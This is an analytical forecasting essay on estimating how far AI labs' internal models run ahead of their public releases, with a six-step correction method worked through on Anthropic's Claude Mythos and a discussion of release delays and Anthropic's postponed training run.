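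Romero's post was partly right, since OpenAI did have a large unreleased model, Orion. But in February Sam Altman announced that Orion would come out as GPT-4.5, the company's last model without built-in reasoning, and that GPT-5 would follow, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of that month, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In the accompanying paper, OpenAI called the model "not a frontier model", but deleted that line within hours, according to Fortune (2025). One reader of Romero's post had objected that a lab could charge more for a large model instead of hiding it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

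Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI probably used less compute to train the GPT-5 it released in August than to train GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Shortly before that release, Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5* that the theory was right except that the hidden teacher was an unnamed model. That version is much harder to check. OpenAI's chart of its pre-trained models shows nothing clearly better than GPT-4.5 until 2026, though the chart may leave out models the company never released. Amodei denied that Anthropic had used a larger model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he seems to have meant the original June 2024 version, while Romero's theory concerned the October update.

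Anyone who accepted the theory in January 2025 would have estimated that OpenAI had a model scoring about 150, eight points above o1, the best model then on sale. OpenAI's strongest known model at the time was o3, which scored 147 when it came out in April. The company was ahead of its public models by perhaps five points, and it had already announced in December 2024 that it was ahead.

Overestimating the gap can also distort the estimated pace of progress, because a forecaster recovers the lab's true rate by dividing the public rate by (1 − L′), where L′ is the rate at which the release delay grows. Suppose public scores rise 10 points a year while the delay grows from one month to four. L′ is then 0.25, and the lab is gaining about 13 points a year. A forecaster who thinks the delay has grown to seven months would calculate 20, and one who thinks it has grown to ten months would calculate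 40. The faster a forecaster thinks the delay is growing, the more a given error in L′ changes the estimate.

### Counting secret methods twice

Forecasters may add a bonus for labs' secret methods to every forecast. This counts those methods twice when the forecast extends a trend in the scores of released models, because the scores already reflect them.

Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute. Most of the gains are around 1.2 times, some are around 2 times, and once in a while one is around 10 times. He guesses that a lab's methods become four times as efficient each year, which means they double in efficiency every six months. Suppose a forecaster hears a reliable rumour that a lab has doubled its efficiency with a secret method over the past half-year. The trend already includes that doubling, so adding it again would put the forecast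 six months too far ahead. If the rumour were of a tenfold gain, only the factor of five beyond the usual doubling would be new, which is about 14 months of extra progress.

Another version of the error is to treat a one-off lead as a faster rate of improvement. At the sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a lab half a year ahead of the public is 6^0.5, or about 2.45, times as efficient. That ratio stays the same as long as the lead remains half a year. A forecaster who multiplies by 2.45 again every year would estimate a 14.7-fold advantage after three years, which is six times too high.

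Adding a bonus to the trend is justified when a method is much better than the ones behind the trend, as reasoning was. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning let OpenAI spend about $20 million on pre-training and match a model with $200 million of pre-training, when both had $2 million of post-training. At the ordinary rate of progress, fourfold a year, a tenfold saving would take about 20 months. Someone who had known about reasoning in June 2024 should have raised their forecast a good deal.

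By 2026 the gain from reasoning was part of the trend, and a forecaster who draws one straight line through the whole period could count it twice. For example, if models gain 10 points a year and also jump 5 points once in the middle of a two-year period, they gain 25 points in total, and a line from the first score to the last rises 12.5 points a year. Extending that line for two more years predicts another 25 points, but the underlying pace gives only 20. Adding another 5 points for reasoning would raise the forecast gain to 30.

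## How should a forecaster correct for the gap?

Forecasters can correct for the gap in six steps. The example below applies them to Anthropic on 1 April 2026, six days before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. The public couldn't test that model then, but METR has since measured it, so we can check the estimate against METR's measurement.

### Step 1: decide which models the question is about

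An estimate of what Anthropic can do could refer to the models it sells, the models its staff use, or the models it could train with its chips and methods. An estimate for the models it sells needs no correction. For the models its staff use, a forecaster has to allow for the release delay. For the models it could train, the forecaster needs estimates of its compute and of how far its methods are ahead of public ones.

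The example asks what Anthropic's staff were using, and measures it by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR usually quotes the horizon for 50% success, but by the spring of 2026 that figure had become very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress, far more than a typical release delay. The upper limit was hard to set because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The example therefore uses the horizon for 80% success, which is shorter and easier to measure.

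### Step 2: extend the public trend to the date in question

A forecaster should use the trend line's value on the date in question, because the newest model on sale is usually some weeks old. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of one hour, which was on METR's trend or slightly below it. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so by 1 April the trend had advanced by nearly two months.

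The doubling time has changed. METR (2026) originally found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it added longer tasks to its tests, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, puts the new pace at ten times a year. That is a doubling every

12 ÷ log2(10) ≈ 3.6 months,

which the example rounds to 4. Another measure gives a similar result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Anthropic's models were gaining 15.7 points a year on the company's own version of the index before Mythos, which would mean a doubling every 3.8 months if points on the two versions are worth the same.

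The public trend on 1 April was therefore about

1 hour × 2^(1.8 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.4 hours.

A forecast made now should take its doubling time from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also covers public models.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would affect public and internal models alike, so it would largely cancel out when comparing them.

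Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line fitted to models that were moving through the easier range would be too steep for the models of 2026.

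### Step 3: add the release delay

If the lab has been improving at the same pace as the public trend, then

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(release delay ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | 2-month delay | 4-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.5× | 2.2× | 3.8× |
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2× | 3.4× |
| 4.8 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.7× |
| 7 months | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2× |

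The row for 4.8 months comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applied METR's idea to a different benchmark and found a range of 3.8 to 5.8 months. For delays of up to four months, the choice between these doubling times changes the answer by less than a factor of 1.5.

On 1 April 2026 an outsider had no official dates for Anthropic's unreleased models. They could reasonably have guessed a delay of two to four months, since competition was pushing companies to release models faster than at the time of GPT-4. That delay gives a multiplier of 1.4 to 2 and an internal horizon of 1.9 to 2.7 hours.

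### Step 4: for models a lab could train, combine compute with the method lead

A forecast of what a lab could train starts from its chips. If software progress multiplies efficiency by r each year and the lab has a method lead of m months, then

effective compute = training compute × r^(m ÷ 12).

| Yearly software progress | 3-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 5.6× |

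In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated Anthropic's training compute from the roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon data-centre project. At peak speed they could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month. Greenblatt assumed a three-month run on a third of the chips at 30% of peak:

1.7 × 10^27 × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

This was half Greenblatt's earlier guess for Mythos. Based on the multipliers in the table, matching the run with the best published recipe would take between 6.6 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The run's actual compute is also uncertain. A reply to the post estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming about 300,000 of the same chips running at 40% of peak.

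Results for public recipes at that scale are hard to find because outsiders can seldom afford such a run. A forecaster can instead convert the method lead into months of ordinary progress. Greenblatt guesses that better methods account for 60 to 80% of AI progress, and more compute and data account for the rest. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, a nine-month method lead therefore equals 5.4 to 7.2 months of overall progress. If the horizon doubles every four months, that lead makes it 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as the same chips would give with public methods. A three-month lead makes it about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long.

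The example doesn't need this step, because it asks about a model that already existed.

### Step 5: allow for a method that outsiders haven't heard of

Past secrets give a rough idea of how often labs have a large advantage that outsiders can't see. In the 70 months between GPT-3's publication and April 2026, OpenAI probably had the Chinchilla rule to itself or shared it with a few rivals for at least 6 months, and had its reasoning method for about 14 months before revealing it. Together that is roughly 20 of the 70 months, or more than a quarter.

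The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out secrets that labs are still keeping. But a secret method doesn't immediately produce a much better model. In late 2023, months after OpenAI's reasoning method first worked, it was reportedly still solving maths problems at grade-school level. A lab is therefore more likely to have a secret method than to have already used one to build a model far above the trend.

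A trend line also includes some of the effect of new methods. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, according to Lee. At METR's original pace of one doubling every 7 months, that would have grown to 32 minutes by December 2024, when the full version of o1 came out with a horizon of 40 minutes. Even the reasoning breakthrough barely stands out from the trend, though the comparison is slightly circular because METR's original trend included o1. Step 5 should therefore cover only a method that would lift a model well above the line.

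A chance of 10 to 20% seems reasonable. The example uses 15% for a horizon at least twice as long as the one from step 3, or at least four to five hours. For a forecast a year ahead, the chance should be higher, perhaps 25%, because the lab has time to scale up a method it has just found.

### Step 6: check for double counting

A forecaster should use step 3 or step 4 for a given model, not both. The trend in released models' scores already includes Anthropic's secret methods, so multiplying the 2.7 hours from step 3 by the 2.5 to 3.5 from step 4 would count those methods twice and give 7 to 9 hours.

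The same problem arises with data that already include internal models. The trend in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes scores for models Anthropic had not released, so anyone who extends that trend has already allowed for the release delay up to the newest model in it.

### How the example turned out

Naam's version of METR's chart puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours.

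| | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, then on sale | 1 hour |
| Public trend on 1 April | 1.4 hours |
| Public trend plus a release delay of 2 to 4 months | 1.9 to 2.7 hours |
| Greenblatt's guess for the best internal models | just under 2 hours |
| Todd's estimate for Mythos, after Anthropic published its index scores | about 6 hours |
| METR's measurement of Mythos Preview | 4 hours |

The public trend was too low by a factor of nearly 3, and correcting for the delay reduced that to a factor of 1.5 to 2. The true value was at the edge of the 15% that step 5 set aside, but this is not a fair test of step 5, because the 15% and the doubling are judgements made after the event.

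Todd suggests two possible reasons why Mythos was above the trend. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and may have caught up, or it may have increased its training compute unusually sharply. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. If compute was the reason, an analyst watching Anthropic's data centres could have seen part of the jump coming, so step 3 is a good point to ask whether the lab has recently gained a lot of chips.

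Even a perfect estimate of the horizon would still describe performance on a benchmark. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their agents can complete 80% of the time in the companies' own research, and finds about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The real-work estimates use data from inside the companies, so they need little or no correction for the release delay. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If so, a lab's real-task horizon less than doubles during a four-month delay.

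### A larger correction for December 2026

The same steps give a larger correction for Anthropic today. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the unreleased models it had seen had finished training between July and October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later, and one of those may have been on METR's list. If the newest model on the list is still unreleased, it finished training about two months ago, and its release delay will be at least that long. Two to four months is therefore a cautious range.

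The correction also depends on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR estimated that the company was improving them about twice as fast as before October 2025. If their time horizons now double every two months instead of every four, a forecaster should multiply the public horizon by 2 for a two-month release delay and by 4 for a four-month delay. The public trend reflects a speed-up only after the release delay, so a forecaster who uses METR's doubling time for public models will tend to correct too little.

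A forecaster has reasons not to adopt 4× immediately. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Growth driven by spending would still improve the internal models, but it is less likely to keep speeding up.

### How existing forecasts treat internal models

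Greenblatt gives separate estimates for public and internal models for the same date. In April, the estimated internal horizon was about 1.7 times the public one, a lead of roughly three months if horizons double every four months. Separating the estimates lets a reader see the gap the forecast assumes and change it. The estimate for Mythos was still too low by half, although Greenblatt knew the model existed and expected better pre-training to make it significantly stronger.

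The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, instead models progress at a leading lab, where AI helps to develop the next AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes two of the milestones that the model predicts: a superhuman AI researcher, which could fully automate AI research, and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. The predicted dates depend on when a lab starts to use an AI for research, and hardly at all on when the public can buy it.

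A forecasting model like this still needs a starting point. If forecasters base it on the best AI model on sale when the lab is four months ahead, every later date will be about four months too late, even if the rest of the forecasting model is right. New information from inside a lab can therefore change the forecast a good deal. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project and others shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi, who wrote the post, thought they should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same thing in public. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

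The choice of date also affects estimates of the pace. Mythos advanced Anthropic's index by about six months of progress. From Opus 4.6 to the announcement was two months, which makes the pace about three times the usual speed. From Opus 4.6 to the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June was four months, which makes it about one and a half times the usual speed. A forecaster studying research inside the lab should use the date training finished, and one studying the effects on customers should use the release date.

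### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

Buck and Anders expect competition to keep shortening the release delay in the near term. A lab that holds back a model can lose some of its lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by not releasing Mythos between February and June.

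Faster copying would also shorten the top labs' lead in training methods. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1, and open-weight models seem to have caught up faster in the agent era than in the reasoning era. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

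Copying does little to shorten the release delay, though. A rival needs access to a model to distil from it, and it may not know which of a lab's methods are worth copying until it sees their results. The method lead could therefore shrink while the gap between public and internal models grows.

### Reasons to expect a larger gap

Buck and Anders think the trend will reverse if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead, because that company could keep its best models for its own research. They also expect companies to sell more finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. Gossip between companies might also decrease. Even if the delay stayed the same, faster progress would make it matter more. Buck's estimate that insiders are 2.5 months ahead corresponds to a time horizon about 1.5 times as long when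 horizons double every four months, and 2.4 times as long when they double every two.

There are early signs of this at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People tend to overestimate such gains, but outside researchers can't use that model.

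Many AI researchers expect labs not to release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most from universities and frontier labs, in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such models, half expected companies to keep them internal, 20% expected a public release, and the rest gave a mixed answer, for example that it would depend on the company. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use.

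The most common reason interviewees gave for holding back a model, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten mentioned limited compute, since chips that are serving customers can't run research. One former lab researcher suggested that a model running on $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Using the same compute to serve customers would bring in about $333,000 if the gross margin is 70%, which is Nesov's guess for Mythos 5. On those numbers, a lab would get three times as much value from using the model internally.

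But labs also need money, and financial pressure was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting public release (10 interviews). A startup founder pointed out that labs have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. Other interviewees expected governments to step in, or thought labs would keep their strongest models and earn revenue by selling weaker versions. In that last case, the public would get new models regularly while the gap grew.

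The interviews are weak evidence about how likely each outcome is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews also took place before Mythos, which Anthropic held back and then released in a public form within four months, an outcome that doesn't fully match either prediction.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

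On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He made the announcement in a follow-up to his September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close.

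The effect on capabilities is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it can keep finding better methods and use them when the run begins. Amodei's description may still be right about competition, because rivals could release a better model during those six weeks.

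Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule from now on would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. In the AI Futures model, that would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

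Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better filters against misuse. This change got less attention but may matter most to a forecaster, because it directly lengthens the release delay, whereas the postponed training run barely affects what the company can do now. A forecaster should move the expected start of Anthropic's next pre-training run back by six weeks, leave the estimate of its research pace almost unchanged, and assume a longer release delay until the hold ends.

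Outsiders can't check any of these dates. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November start and the delay. But the company had already told investors in its October securities filing that it was delaying a run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Amodei has proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Lifland supports. Those evaluators could confirm when a lab finished a model and when its staff began to use it, the two dates a forecaster most needs for step 3.
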